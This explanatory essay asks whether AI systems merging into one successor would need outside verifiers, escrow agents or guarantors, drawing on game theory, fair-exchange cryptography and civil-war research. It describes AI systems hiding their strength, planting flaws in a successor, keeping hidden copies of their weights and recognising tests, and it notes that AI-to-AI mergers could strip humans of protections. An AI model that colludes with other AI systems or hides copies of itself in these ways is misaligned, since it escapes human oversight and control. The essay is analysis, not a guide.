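# Third-party guarantors and escrow agents for mergers between rival AI systems

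## Why might AI systems that want to merge need an outsider?

In a merger between AI systems, two systems with different goals would hand their resources to one successor, which would pursue an agreed compromise between those goals. No one has carried out such a merger. The idea comes from a small body of writing, much of it on mailing lists and web forums, about how very capable AI systems might avoid fighting each other. This writing draws on game theory and on political scientists' explanations of war. Most of these writers accept that a merger could leave both systems better off, but they disagree about whether the two systems could complete one by themselves or would need a third party that both trust.

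### A compromise in one machine

The idea goes back at least to *trade or merge?*, a message that Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list in July 2008 (Dai 2008). Companies that want to cooperate can trade, which brings the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which brings agency costs, the losses that arise because managers and employees pursue their own interests. Dai thought that AI systems could escape this choice. Two systems could build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much the system wants it. Each original would need to check the new system only during its construction, which seemed to Dai much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs.

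In symbols, if U₁ and U₂ are the two utility functions and w₁ and w₂ the weights, the successor maximizes

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Suppose U₁ is the number of paperclips, U₂ is the number of thumbtacks, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A plan that yields 10 paperclips and 5 thumbtacks scores 8, and a plan that yields 6 paperclips and 12 thumbtacks scores 8.4, so the successor picks the second.

In a story by the writer Scott Alexander, included in the LessWrong forum's reference entry *Values handshakes*, two superintelligent systems meet in space. One wants to make paperclips and the other thumbtacks, and both can predict that the paperclip maker would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the universe between them, but if they trust each other, they can do better by both rewriting themselves as a single system that makes the two products in a 60–40 mix. Each resource then goes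 to the product it suits best, and any third party faces a united opponent. Forum writers call this kind of deal a value handshake. The weights reflect each system's strength, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* states that such bargains follow power, regardless of people's intuitions about fairness.

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the formula do not by themselves produce a 60–40 mix. If every lump of matter made either product equally well, a successor with these utilities would make only paperclips, since each one scores 0.6 against a thumbtack's 0.4. Within two months, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described a closely related problem. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and a second AI has the same goal for staples. They cannot both succeed, though a war could make both fail.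 A successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal has the better chance, even if the difference is tiny. The AI on the losing side can predict this and will refuse to merge. It should agree only if the successor gives its goal something near an even chance, for instance by flipping a coin once and serving the winner from then on.

Differences of belief also make merging harder. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two parties who disagree about how the world works and build a machine to act for both of them. He showed that fixed weights on their utility functions are not enough to make the machine's policy Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other. The machine has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs and shift priority over time toward the party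 whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If the parties start with equal weights and the machine then observes something to which one party had given a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the weights become four to one in favor of the first party.

Both parties accept this rule in advance because each expects its own beliefs to prove accurate. But the rule makes the deal harder to police, because one party may lose most of its say after it has given up the means to object.

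### Where the deal can break

The proposals differ in detail, but a merger would go through roughly five steps.

| Step | What the two systems do | How one of them could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain | Settle the weights | Bluff about its strength, or hide it |
| Design | Write the successor's program | Plant a flaw that favours its own goal |
| Build | Construct the successor at a site both can watch | Swap code or components unseen |
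| Transfer | Hand over computers, money, equipment and access | Hold back its share, or seize what the other has given up |
| Shut down | Switch off the originals | Keep a hidden copy or a reserve |

If one system cheats in the first three steps, the damage comes later, and the other can still leave with its resources intact if it notices in time, though it may have revealed a good deal about itself. Transfer creates a defection window, which lasts from when one system has given up some of its power until the successor can defend itself. During this window, the other system may be able to profit by breaking the deal. Shutdown can extend the window, because two systems that promise to switch off at the same instant each have a reason to be late.

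Political scientists know this situation as a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that war is costly. If both sides will pay for fighting, then under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both would prefer, so a theory of war between rational states has to explain why they fail to reach it. Fearon found two convincing answers. One is private information: each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. The other is the commitment problem, in which a settlement that both prefer to war is out of reach because at least one side would have an incentive to renege on it. (He allowed a third answer, that some issues cannot be divided, but thought it weaker.)

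Suppose systems A and B are considering a merger, and the resources at stake are worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting whatever the outcome, so A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. A merger worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B is better for both. But suppose A transfers first, and this raises B's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.8. B would then expect 0.7 from attacking, more than the 0.4 it was promised, and A would expect only 0.1. Since A can foresee this, it will not transfer. If it sees no other way to settle the matter, it will fight at the start for its expected 0.5, even though neither side has misjudged anything or lied.

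Fearon argued that preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can, comes from this inability to make binding promises rather than from the shift in power itself. In a merger, the parties bring about the shift themselves as part of the deal. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* cites Robert Powell and other international relations scholars for the broader view that nations cannot avoid conflict indefinitely, mainly because they have no reliable way to commit to peace even when they would prefer it. The nearest human parallel is civil war, where the political scientist Barbara Walter found that settlements seldom hold without an outside guarantor while the armies disband.

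One remedy is for each side to transfer its assets in small portions, waiting for the other to do the same before continuing. This reduces how much each side risks at each step, and it might be enough for money or computing time. It works less well for assets that can't be divided, such as sole control of a weapon or a legal privilege, or when a single portion would shift the military balance.

### The case for managing alone

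In his first message, Dai suggested that a trusted third party might help minds that could not merge but could rewrite themselves to verify and enforce their agreement. Groups of such minds would keep combining until two were left, and he asked who would then be the third party.

By 2009 Dai had described a way for AI systems to merge without an outsider. It built on a proposal by Tim Freeman, another SL4 contributor, for how one AI could prove to another what program it runs. Because system A's existing hardware could conceal anything, a new machine is built from scratch under system B's supervision to run the program that A claims as its own. A then transfers its resources to that machine and shuts down. Dai pointed out that two systems could merge the same way, by watching the construction of a machine that runs a program they have agreed on and then both transferring their resources to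 it. He called this secure joint construction and compared it to having a court enforce a contract, though the parties would not need a court.

The remaining problem is the defection window, and Dai's solution to it is the best argument that no outsider is needed. The parties build the response to cheating into the successor. If only one party makes its transfer, the successor acts exactly as that party would have acted. It carries out the compromise only if both make their transfers.

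With the numbers above, A now loses nothing by transferring its resources first. If B holds back, those resources sit in a machine that behaves just like A, so A still expects 0.5 from war. B still expects 0.3, less than the 0.4 it would get by transferring, so B transfers too. No one has to punish anyone, and it does not matter who moves first.

Dai and others on the forum also treated the arrangement as a formal game, and argued informally that it can sustain any agreement that gives each player at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. That covers nearly every agreement worth making. The rules of Dai's game provide a construction service that takes a program from each player and faithfully builds the corresponding machine. In practice, somebody would have to run that service, or the parties would have to build the machine in a way that prevented either from interfering.

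A decade later, Dai (2019) argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems able to merge would have no reason to keep laws for settling disputes among themselves, so humans should not count on those laws for protection. He also saw a problem for safety research, since an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it apparently could not merge with one that does not, and this might put it at a competitive disadvantage. Both conclusions assume that AI systems can merge easily, which would not be true if a merger needed a powerful and trustworthy outsider.

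### What each side would have to see

The secure merger requires that both systems can verify what the successor will do, and that the successor is kept somewhere neither can tamper with it during construction and throughout the transfer. Dai acknowledged assuming that the necessary technology would be available.

The more obvious difficulty is securing the site where the successor runs. A successor that holds half of A's resources and none of B's is a target, and programming it to act as A would does little to protect A if B can cut the power or overrun the building. That clause in its program also depends on the successor knowing whether B has transferred everything. A software system can leave copies of itself elsewhere, and A will not notice that B has kept an asset if A never knew the asset existed.

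Critics have focused on verification. As Leskelä observes, early writing on AI safety tended to assume systems with elegant designs that a similar intelligence could read. Developers instead train very large networks without writing in the goals by hand. If the most capable future systems come from similar methods, they may be as opaque to one another as human brains are to humans. They might be worse off than humans, who share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted to social life. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) likens AI systems reading each other's source code to people trying to cooperate by studying each other's MRI scans.

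According to the same post, AI systems are unlikely to have explicit utility functions to combine. Present systems have none. No one can isolate the part of a language model that holds its goals and give it a weight of 0.6. Developers today "merge" models by combining their numerical parameters, but this is a different operation, and it gives the parties no evident way to set w₁ and w₂.

Dai has replied that a merger does not strictly need a formula. Two systems might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, or negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise in some looser sense. Leskelä similarly grants that very capable systems might redesign themselves to be readable because they benefit from being trustworthy, in which case early systems would be poor at making commitments and their successors good at it. But she adds that a system could change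 something in its surroundings before making itself readable, and that ruling this out would take considerable effort. If one party is more skilled than the other, or merely has skills the other lacks, it may still be able to hide its intentions.

Opacity still matters even though the parties inspect only the new machine and could try to make its design clear. A successor that can act exactly as A or B would has to contain both systems, or something equivalent to them. If A is an opaque network, B must satisfy itself that an opaque copy of its rival will stay dormant inside the machine to which B is about to give everything. The provision that protects each party from a failed transfer therefore brings back the inspection problem that building from scratch was meant to avoid. A simpler fallback, such as returning the deposits, would be easier to check, but the successor or somebody else would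 have to hold them safely in the meantime.

The argument that AI systems could merge without an outsider follows from its assumptions, but no existing system meets those assumptions, and we can only guess whether future systems will. Until they do, an outsider would have to provide what the parties cannot, which could mean doing any of several jobs.

### Four kinds of outsider

A **verifier** only checks and reports. It might inspect the successor's program, watch the construction site or count what each side has contributed. Leskelä suggests a far more capable AI that judges whether other systems intend to keep their promises, which would be a verifier as long as it does not also punish. A verifier is most useful before the transfer, when a party can still withdraw after a bad report. An accurate report does not help A once B has seized its assets.

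An **escrow agent** holds what the parties deposit and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. A and B would each make a deposit with the agent. If both deposits arrived and the successor passed its tests, the agent would transfer everything to the successor. Otherwise, it would return each deposit. In the numerical example, this keeps A's transfer from raising B's chance of winning a war, provided B cannot seize A's deposit from the agent. The drawback is that the agent temporarily controls everything.

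A **guarantor** promises to protect the parties or punish a breach while they carry out the deal. It can leave the assets where they are. It ensures that B would lose more than it would gain by attacking during this window. To do that, the guarantor needs strength of its own and a credible willingness to use it.

In game theory, a **mediator** acts for the players who delegate their move to it, whereas a diplomatic mediator only helps the parties talk. It follows a rule that everyone knows in advance. For example, it might carry out the joint plan if both players delegate, and defend the delegating player if only one does. Dai's successor, which has instructions for a failed transfer, is very nearly such a mediator, except that the parties build it themselves and it never gives the resources back.

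## What would the outsider have to do, and how strong would it have to be?

Checking, holding and punishing come up at different points in a merger and require different kinds of strength. Somebody has to do five things, in this order.

| Task | Who can do it | What the work demands |
|---|---|---|
| Check the successor's design | Verifier | Enough skill to find a hidden flaw, and access to the program and the building site |
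| Take the deposits | Escrow agent | Safe custody |
| Confirm that both sides have delivered | Verifier or escrow agent | A reliable list of what each side owned at the start |
| Release the deposits to the successor, or return them | Escrow agent | A rule agreed in advance, with a deadline |
| Punish a breach | Guarantor | Force or leverage, and the will to use it |

A mediator in the game-theoretic sense could do the three middle tasks. One body could take on all five, but if separate bodies handle checking and custody, the checker holds nothing it could steal and the custodian doesn't need a deep understanding of AI design.

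### Lessons from digital swaps

Computer scientists have worked on a smaller version of this problem for decades. In a fair exchange, two parties who distrust each other swap electronic items over a network, such as a payment for a piece of software. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner list three requirements. First, if both parties follow the rules and both items match their descriptions, each party gets what it wanted. Second, a party that follows the rules always reaches a definite end, either success or cancellation. Third, if anyone cheats, no honest party loses anything valuable.

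In 1980 Even and Yacobi proved that two such parties cannot meet these requirements just by sending each other messages. Suppose they could, and suppose A first has enough information to use B's item after round n. B will take part in round n only if it could already use A's item after some earlier round. But then B could have stopped after that earlier round and left A with nothing usable, so the exchange was not fair.

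The proof covers digital items that nobody can take back once they have changed hands. A merger differs from such a swap because both sides' deposits go to the successor, and many of them are physical. Still, the proof rules out replacing the outsider with a clever ordering of messages. Dai's secure merger is consistent with the proof because the jointly built machine serves as the third party.

The simplest remedy is for both parties to send their items to a trustee, which checks them and forwards them only if both pass. Pagnia and colleagues show why this checking is difficult. Only A knows exactly what it wants from B, so A may have to supply the test. A dishonest A could write a test that secretly sends B's item to A and then reports a failure. The trustee can prevent this by running the test in a sealed environment, but then the test cannot consult outside sources, even when it needs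 to. B can also cheat if it sees that A's test only looks for certain keywords, by submitting a worthless text that contains them. Similarly, in a merger, if the parties publish the tests for the successor, either of them can try to design a successor that passes and still favors its own goal.

The outsider would have less to do if it were called in only when there is a dispute. Cryptographers call such arrangements optimistic. But Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely optimistic protocol for signing contracts, a player who behaves optimistically gives its opponent an advantage. Roughly, a signer that waits for its counterpart when it could call the outsider lets the counterpart decide whether the deal goes through. That is a reason to involve the outsider from the start when each side's whole position is at stake.

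The outsider also has to be available when the parties need it. On a network with unpredictable delays, A cannot tell whether B is slow or has quit, so somebody has to set a deadline and accept that it will sometimes cancel an honest deal. An escrow agent that stops responding while holding the deposits harms the depositors as much as if it had stolen them.

### A worked example

In this invented example, A and B each hold 50 units of resources. If they fight, each is left with 40. A completed merger is worth 55 to each. If A hands over first and B keeps everything, B gets 90 and A gets 5. If a guarantor punishes B for this, B gets 10 instead. Each system tries to maximize the number of units it expects on average.

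Without a guarantor, this is the commitment problem again. B prefers 90 to 55, so A never hands over, and together they lose the 30 units the merger would have added.

Now suppose a guarantor punishes a defector with probability q. Let C be the value of the completed merger to B, D what B gets by defecting unpunished, and P what a punished defector gets. Defecting is then worth qP + (1 − q)D on average, and B does at least as well by completing the merger if

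C ≥ qP + (1 − q)D

which rearranges to

q ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

With these numbers, q must be at least (90 − 55)/(90 − 10) = 35/80 = 0.4375. A guarantor that punishes this harshly can therefore leave more than half of all breaches unpunished and still deter B. If the punishment only reduced B's payoff to 40, the conflict payoff, q would have to be at least 0.7. If it left B with more than 55, even certain punishment would not deter B.

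A can also lower the required q by handing over in portions, which reduces what B can gain by defecting. If B can get at most 65 that way, the required q falls to 10/55, or about 0.18.

q depends on both whether someone detects the breach and whether the guarantor then acts on it. If a verifier catches 80% of breaches and the guarantor acts on 60% of those, q is 0.48, which is enough to deter B. If the verifier catches only 70%, q is 0.42, and B defects. The required q rises to about 0.49 if B faces a 10% chance of punishment even when it keeps the deal, because completing the merger is then worth only 50.5 to it.

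None of this yet gives A enough reason to go first, since punishing B does not return A's resources. Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will complete. Going first is worth 55p + 5(1 − p), and refusing is worth 40, so A should go first only if

55p + 5(1 − p) ≥ 40

which means that p must be at least 0.7.

If A were certain that B faced a q above 0.4375 and that B had made the same calculation, it could set p at 1. But B might think the guarantor is bluffing, or might value the outcomes differently than A supposes. So the guarantor has to be credible to B, and A has to be at least 70% sure that it is. Restitution would lower that threshold. If the guarantor recovered enough to leave a betrayed A with 30 units instead of 5, A would need only 40% confidence. If it could restore A to 40, A would have nothing to lose by going first.

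The outsider's fee, by contrast, raises the required q and p. If the fee takes 5 units from each side's gain, the merger is worth 50 to each, and the required q rises to 0.5 and the required p to about 0.78. A total fee of 30 would use up both sides' entire gain from merging.

### How strong is strong enough?

A guarantor's job is hardest if it arrives late. Once B has kept everything, it controls 90 of the original 100 units, and the guarantor must force it down to 10. An outsider that could easily have beaten B at the start might now lose to it. The guarantor must therefore be stronger than the two parties combined, unless it can act before B puts A's resources to use or it controls something B needs, such as its electricity.

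Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how the United States and China might build such an enforcer for an agreement to share future resources. Each would contribute to an impartial military strong enough to deter either country from breaking the deal. AI systems bound to the deal's terms would control it. The essay acknowledges that nothing like this has ever been feasible between great powers, since any enforcer strong enough to be credible is also worth capturing. The hope is that the two countries could design these AI systems together and make the systems' motives easy to check.

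Force may also be a poor way to complete a merger. In *26 Capital Acquisition Corp., et al. v. Tiger Resort Asia LITD*, a dispute over a corporate merger, the court refused to order the companies to go through with the deal, partly because carrying out such an order would require someone to work out what remained to be done and commit the resources to do it. A guarantor could similarly be able to punish an AI system that stops cooperating but unable to finish the successor without it.

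An escrow agent changes the example more than a guarantor does. If B fails to deposit, A gets its 50 units back and does no worse than the 40 it would get from conflict. Going first is now worth 55p + 40(1 − p), which is never less than 40, so A no longer needs to trust B. B also can't get 90, because neither party can take the other's resources.

But once both parties have deposited, the agent holds all 100 units. Suppose a dishonest agent would keep them and leave each party with 5. A must then be at least 70% sure that the agent is honest, the same confidence it previously needed in B. Escrow therefore helps only if the agent is easier to trust than the rival, which depends partly on how easy the agent is to bribe.

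The escrow agent needs less force than the guarantor because it only has to withstand B at its original strength, not B with A's resources added. It is in most danger between the two deposits, when it holds A's 50 units and B still has all of its own. After the second deposit, neither party should have much left to attack with, and the main threats are the agent itself and anyone outside the deal.

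A verifier needs no force, but it may need to be far more intelligent than the systems it examines. In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä proposes an arbitrator that judges whether AI systems will keep their promises. Several systems would build it together, so that none could easily bias it in secret. She asks how much more capable than those systems it would have to be, and draws a discouraging comparison with humans studying the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons and a human has about 86 billion, yet after years of effort humans still mostly cannot work out the worm's behavior from its wiring.

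One reader replied that this comparison may be unfair, because biologists have mapped the worm's connections but not their strengths, while an AI system could hand over its complete network for others to run. The verifier could then put a copy of A into invented situations where it would benefit from betrayal and watch what it did. That seems right, though a capable system might recognize the test.

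Leskelä's arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the systems it judged grew, and might take more resources to run than the deals it made possible were worth. She thinks this burden could be temporary if most of the valuable agreements come early. A merger needs a verifier for even less time, since the verifier can stop once the successor is running safely.

### What a system can really hand over

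Escrow only works if a party that deposits something no longer has it. Model weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine its behavior, can be copied like any other file. If A deposits its weights and keeps a copy, A has given up nothing, and the agent now has a copy of A.

A could promise that it had deleted every other copy, but it could not prove this. A certificate of deletion for ordinary data can only show that one copy is gone, as *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains. Quantum states avoid this problem because they cannot in general be copied. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019), Broadbent and Islam showed how to encrypt a message in quantum states so that the recipient can later prove that it has given up any chance of reading it. They compare this to handing back a locked safe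 without ever having had the key.

This does not help with A's own weights, because A has had the key all along and has been running the weights as ordinary data on ordinary chips.

Weights cannot be run without hardware, however, and a chip can only be in one place at a time, so chips are the more useful deposit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could count the chips in a data center, match them against unique identifiers and compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. It adds that inspectors may find it easy to confirm that a site is secure against chip theft, but harder to confirm the much higher security needed to protect weights. An escrow agent is therefore likely to be better at holding chips than at keeping weights secret.

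A might be able to put its chips in escrow without moving them out of its building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses a proposal by Kulp and colleagues called offline licensing, in which AI chips regularly send out certificates and lose some of their functions unless they receive a confirmation in time. If the escrow agent sent the confirmations, it would hold control over A's chips. It could later return that control to A, or stop sending confirmations and let the chips lose those functions.

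Money is easy to deposit with the agent. Electricity works in a similar way if the agent controls the connection. Control of physical systems, such as factories or robots, is harder to hand over because A can keep a copy of the password. A gives up control of a factory only when someone disables the old password.

Forethought points out that an escrow agent cannot hold wealth a party does not own yet, which matters if most of a system's wealth is still to come. A deposit of nearly everything A has in January might be a small part of what A controls by December.

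The agent needs to take enough of each party's chips, power, money and access that a hidden copy of that party's weights would have little to run on. Counting the machines at a known site is not enough, because the copy might be running on rented computers elsewhere. Taking the party's money as well makes renting harder.

### Calling off the merger

Companies already put money aside for mergers that may never happen. A SPAC, for example, is a shell company that raises money from the public to merge with a private business. If it finds no partner, it must return its investors' money, less expenses, as the court explains in *26 Capital Acquisition Corp., et al. v. Tiger Resort Asia LITD*. Most of what an AI system could deposit would be harder to return intact.

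| Deposit | Does the owner give it up? | What comes back if the merger fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only if no other copy exists | The file, though the agent may have kept a copy |
| Chips | Yes | The same chips, older and perhaps altered |
| Electricity supply | Yes, while the agent controls it | The supply, but not the lost working time |
| Money | Yes | The sum, less fees |
| Access to physical systems | Only after a change of locks | Access, after another change of locks |
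| Secrets shown to the other party | No | Nothing |

For the weights, certified deletion becomes useful again, because the agent, unlike A, never needs to hold the key. If A deposited its weights in encrypted quantum form and the merger failed, the agent could prove that it had kept nothing readable. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) covers almost this case, in which a customer with only ordinary computers wants to store data on a quantum server, then retrieve or erase it. The agent would need quantum hardware and could not inspect the encrypted deposit.

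Secrets are a worse problem. To bargain and to check the successor, A may have to show B what it can do and how it would fight. Suppose the merger then fails and A gets all 50 units back, but B has learned enough that A's expected payoff from conflict falls from 40 to 30. If p is the chance that the merger is completed, joining is worth 55p + 30(1 − p) to A. That is at least 40 only if p is at least 40%, even with a perfect escrow agent.

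*Agenda*, which proposes ways for humans to trade with AI systems that do not share their goals, suggests a "negotiation box" to limit such leaks. Each side sends a delegate into a sealed environment, the delegates announce only their conclusion, and someone then destroys the box and wipes the delegates' memories. The conclusion itself still reveals some information, since a side that accepts poor terms probably had poor alternatives.

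The parties also need a rule for who may cancel and when. Pagnia and colleagues call an item revocable if a trustee can cancel it after delivery, as with some card payments, and recommend that its owner send it first. They insist that only the trustee should have this power, because otherwise a party could complete the exchange and then take its own item back. They also describe a case where one party asks the trustee to cancel just after the other has asked it to complete, and the trustee can still complete. The parties to a merger would have to agree in advance which request takes priority.

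Returning the deposits gives the parties another chance to defect. If the agent returns A's 50 units before B's, A can attack while B has nothing. The agent would have to return both deposits at once, or in alternating portions. Idle resources may also lose value at different rates. If B's chips are out of date by the time it gets them back and A's are not, B is weaker than before even though both got back exactly what they deposited. The agent could compensate B for the difference if the two parties can agree on what it is worth.

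A merger can be worth trying even if it isn't perfectly reversible. Forethought makes the general point that parties can accept some risk of failure in an attractive deal, especially if they have a fairly reliable way to recover what they staked.

Recovery gets much harder once the successor is running and the originals have shut down. Some flaws in the successor's design may only show later, so the agent might hold back part of the deposits until then. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* has a similar plan for paying AI systems that help with safety work, in which most of the payment would probably sit in escrow until people could judge in hindsight whether the AI had really cooperated. That AI, or a foundation acting for it, would still be there to benefit. After a merger, A is gone, and the agent would have nobody to repay unless it had also kept a sealed copy of A that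 it could restart.

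## What does civil-war research show about outside guarantors?

The payoffs in the worked example were invented, so they can't show how often outside guarantors succeed. The best evidence on that comes from civil wars, where two armed rivals sometimes agree to disband their forces and live under one government.

Walter (1997) notes in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. Most of the other civil wars ended with one side destroyed, driven out or forced to give in. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars she studied, and in 16 of those 17 they drafted at least a cease-fire, but many of them still went back to war. This counts against the common explanation that enemies in a civil war hate each other too much to compromise, or want things they cannot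 share.

### Why enemies who agree keep fighting

When two states make peace, their armies go home but don't disband. If one state breaks the treaty, the other can defend itself roughly as well as it could before signing. States can also limit the damage from cheating with buffer zones, allies and early-warning systems, so they can risk making peace.

The two sides in a civil war cannot do this, because a reunited country is supposed to have one army. A settlement therefore requires each side to send its soldiers home and give up its territory before any police force or court is strong enough to protect it. While one side is disarming, its rival could win outright by attacking. Walter argues that this same commitment problem can destroy a settlement even if the political terms satisfy everyone and both sides sincerely want peace. Fear also makes each side quick to treat a minor violation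 as the start of an attack.

Walter argues that any plan for the two sides to disarm in stages on their own, much as the parties to a merger might transfer their assets in portions, eventually leaves one side too weak to defend itself. A patient enemy only has to wait for that point. Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, adds that weapons are easy to buy and hide, so a side can hand over rifles in public while keeping its best regiments ready. Disarming first would be a convincing signal of good faith but could be suicidal, and safer signals are easy for a dishonest side to copy.

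She also argues that even a disarmament plan that is 95% safe may be unacceptable to people who could be wiped out. In the earlier example, A would go first if it was at least 70% sure that B would not betray it. For A to refuse at 95%, it would have to value being betrayed at less than -245 units, but the example set that value at 5. People who expect a massacre may well see betrayal as that bad, but an AI system that cared only about its expected resources would not. This part of her argument may therefore apply less to mergers than the rest.

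An outside guarantor can deter an attack only if the combatants believe its threats, which Walter says requires three things. The guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the peace, such as an alliance or investments in the country. It must have enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and be willing to use it. It must also demonstrate its resolve, for instance by stationing troops where an attack would hit them. The guarantor does not have to be neutral. White Rhodesians thought Britain was biased in their favor, and this seems to have made them more confident about the settlement that created Zimbabwe.

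The theory is about enemies who want a deal but are afraid to carry it out. A guarantee cannot help if one side would rather keep fighting than accept any available terms.

### Forty-one civil wars

To test the theory, Walter examined every civil war that ended between 1940 and 1990 and met the criteria of the Correlates of War project, a widely used database of armed conflicts. The criteria require at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, fighting inside a recognized border, the government as a main participant, and effective resistance by both sides. She counted a settlement as successful if the combatants drafted it together, the opposition survived as a bargaining party, and the war did not resume for at least five years.

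Any promise by an outside power, explicit or implied, to protect the combatants while they carried out the treaty counted as a guarantee. A guarantee was weak if it was only a public promise by the outside power's leader or envoy, moderate if at least 500 soldiers deployed beforehand, and strong if at least 10,000 did. Six settlements had a guarantee.

| Settlement | What outsiders supplied | Strength |
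|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1958 | About 14,000 American troops | Strong |
| Lebanon, 1976 | A Syrian force of 30,000 | Strong |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | Foreign troops, mostly American | Moderate |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | 1,200 Commonwealth troops | Moderate |
| Nicaragua, 1989 | 800 Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers | Moderate |
| Sudan, 1972 | The Ethiopian emperor's personal promise | Weak |

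All six wars with outside guarantees ended in a successful settlement, compared with only two of the other 35. That comparison overstates the effect of guarantees, because in most of those 35 wars nobody was negotiating. A fairer comparison includes only the 17 wars with serious talks, and a stricter one includes only those where the two sides had reached a political settlement. Walter's 1999 article makes the stricter comparison possible because it sorts the 17 wars by how far the talks got.

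| Wars compared | Settled with a guarantee | Settled without one |
|---|---|---|
| All civil wars | 6 of 6 | 2 of 35 |
| Wars with serious talks | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 |
| Wars with a political settlement agreed | 6 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

The last row is closest to the situation of two AI systems that have already settled their weights. Even there, the gap is large.

The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter argues that they support her theory, because neither war was mainly between two organized partisan armies. Armed peasants did most of the fighting in Colombia, and the Yemeni royalists had to negotiate with tribal leaders for each large operation. Once the politicians agreed, they could buy the loyalty of the generals or the tribes, so neither side had to go through a dangerous period of disarming. Her explanation is plausible, but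 she offered it after seeing the results.

Guarantees predicted successful settlements far better than any rival explanation did. The correlation between the two was 0.84, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.38 for a military stalemate, 0.37 for the share of the population killed in battle and 0.33 for the length of the war. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others, with three of 12 ending in a settlement, compared with five of 29 non-ethnic wars. Among the 17 wars with talks, the correlations for length and deaths fell almost to zero, while the correlation for guarantees was still 0.78. Long wars and heavy losses seem to make enemies more likely to negotiate without helping them reach a settlement.

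However, Walter could not convincingly test all these factors together. No guaranteed settlement in her data had failed, and the usual statistical model works poorly when one factor predicts success perfectly.

### A share of power

In her 1999 article, Walter added that disarmed combatants fear what will happen once the guarantor leaves. Whoever wins the first election could take over the courts and the army and shut the loser out for good, so a promise of free elections does little to reassure a side that expects to lose them.

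Combatants ask for a share of power that does not depend on votes. Colombia's two parties split government posts equally and took turns holding the presidency. Mozambique's government and rebels each agreed to contribute 15,000 soldiers to the new army, and the rebels could stay in the regions they held until the elections. Such arrangements can paralyze a government, but Walter suggests that former enemies may like this, because a paralyzed government cannot do them much harm.

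Guarantees and power-sharing can partly replace each other. Sudan's settlement had the weakest guarantee of the six, but it gave the south its own regional government and half the command of the army stationed there. Lebanon's two settlements had vague political terms and the largest foreign forces. But power-sharing alone did not work in Uganda or Chad. Both countries' settlements had specific political terms, but peacekeepers never arrived, and the settlements collapsed.

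Walter later extended her data to 1992 and divided the path to peace into three steps: starting talks, agreeing on terms and carrying them out. About half of the civil wars that began after 1940 reached formal talks. Of these negotiations, 62% produced a signed bargain, but the combatants never carried out almost half of those bargains, so only about a third of all negotiations brought peace. Costly fighting helped start the talks, while a stalemate or a mediator helped the sides agree on terms. Carrying out the terms depended mainly on a guaranteed share of power and a third party to enforce or verify demobilization.

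This makes the claim narrower and more believable than the 1997 version. An outsider helps enemies through the period when they are giving up their weapons, but it does not make them want peace, nor does it find the terms for them.

Power-sharing is harder to apply to a merger. The weights in the successor's goals give each party a share of the outcome, but neither party keeps anything like 15,000 soldiers to defend it.

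### Tests by other researchers

In 2001, Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild used survival analysis to study how long negotiated settlements of civil wars last. Consistent with Walter's findings, settlements lasted longer when a third party promised to enforce them. They also lasted longer when they gave threatened groups control of their own territory. The war and the country also mattered, since settlements lasted longer after long wars and in countries that had previously been democracies.

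Virginia Page Fortna studied whether peacekeepers make peace last longer after civil wars. She found that they tend to go where peace is harder to keep, and that once she adjusted for this, war was much less likely to resume where they were present. In her 2008 book *Does Peacekeeping Work?* she also concluded that small, lightly armed missions operating with both sides' consent are often as effective as larger missions with authority to use force. Small missions can reassure each side about the other's intentions and keep an accident from turning into a battle, even if they aren't strong enough to defeat the combatants.

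In 2021 Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Fortna reviewed the quantitative research on peacekeeping. They reported that almost all of the studies link peacekeeping with better outcomes, including more successful settlements and longer peace, despite using different data and statistical methods. Two of the three reviewers had produced some of the best-known results, but one researcher's choices are unlikely to explain agreement across so many studies.

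*Window for Peace* (Dwyer, 2017) counts a peace operation as a guarantee only if it aims to make security steps, such as disbanding troops or reforming the police, less risky. Peacekeepers who only organize elections or deliver aid do not qualify under this definition. If studies of peacekeeping include those missions, some of the benefit they find may come from work that no guarantor of a merger would do.

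### Easy cases and small numbers

Outside powers choose which settlements to guarantee. If they back only those that would have succeeded anyway, guarantees could look effective while doing nothing.

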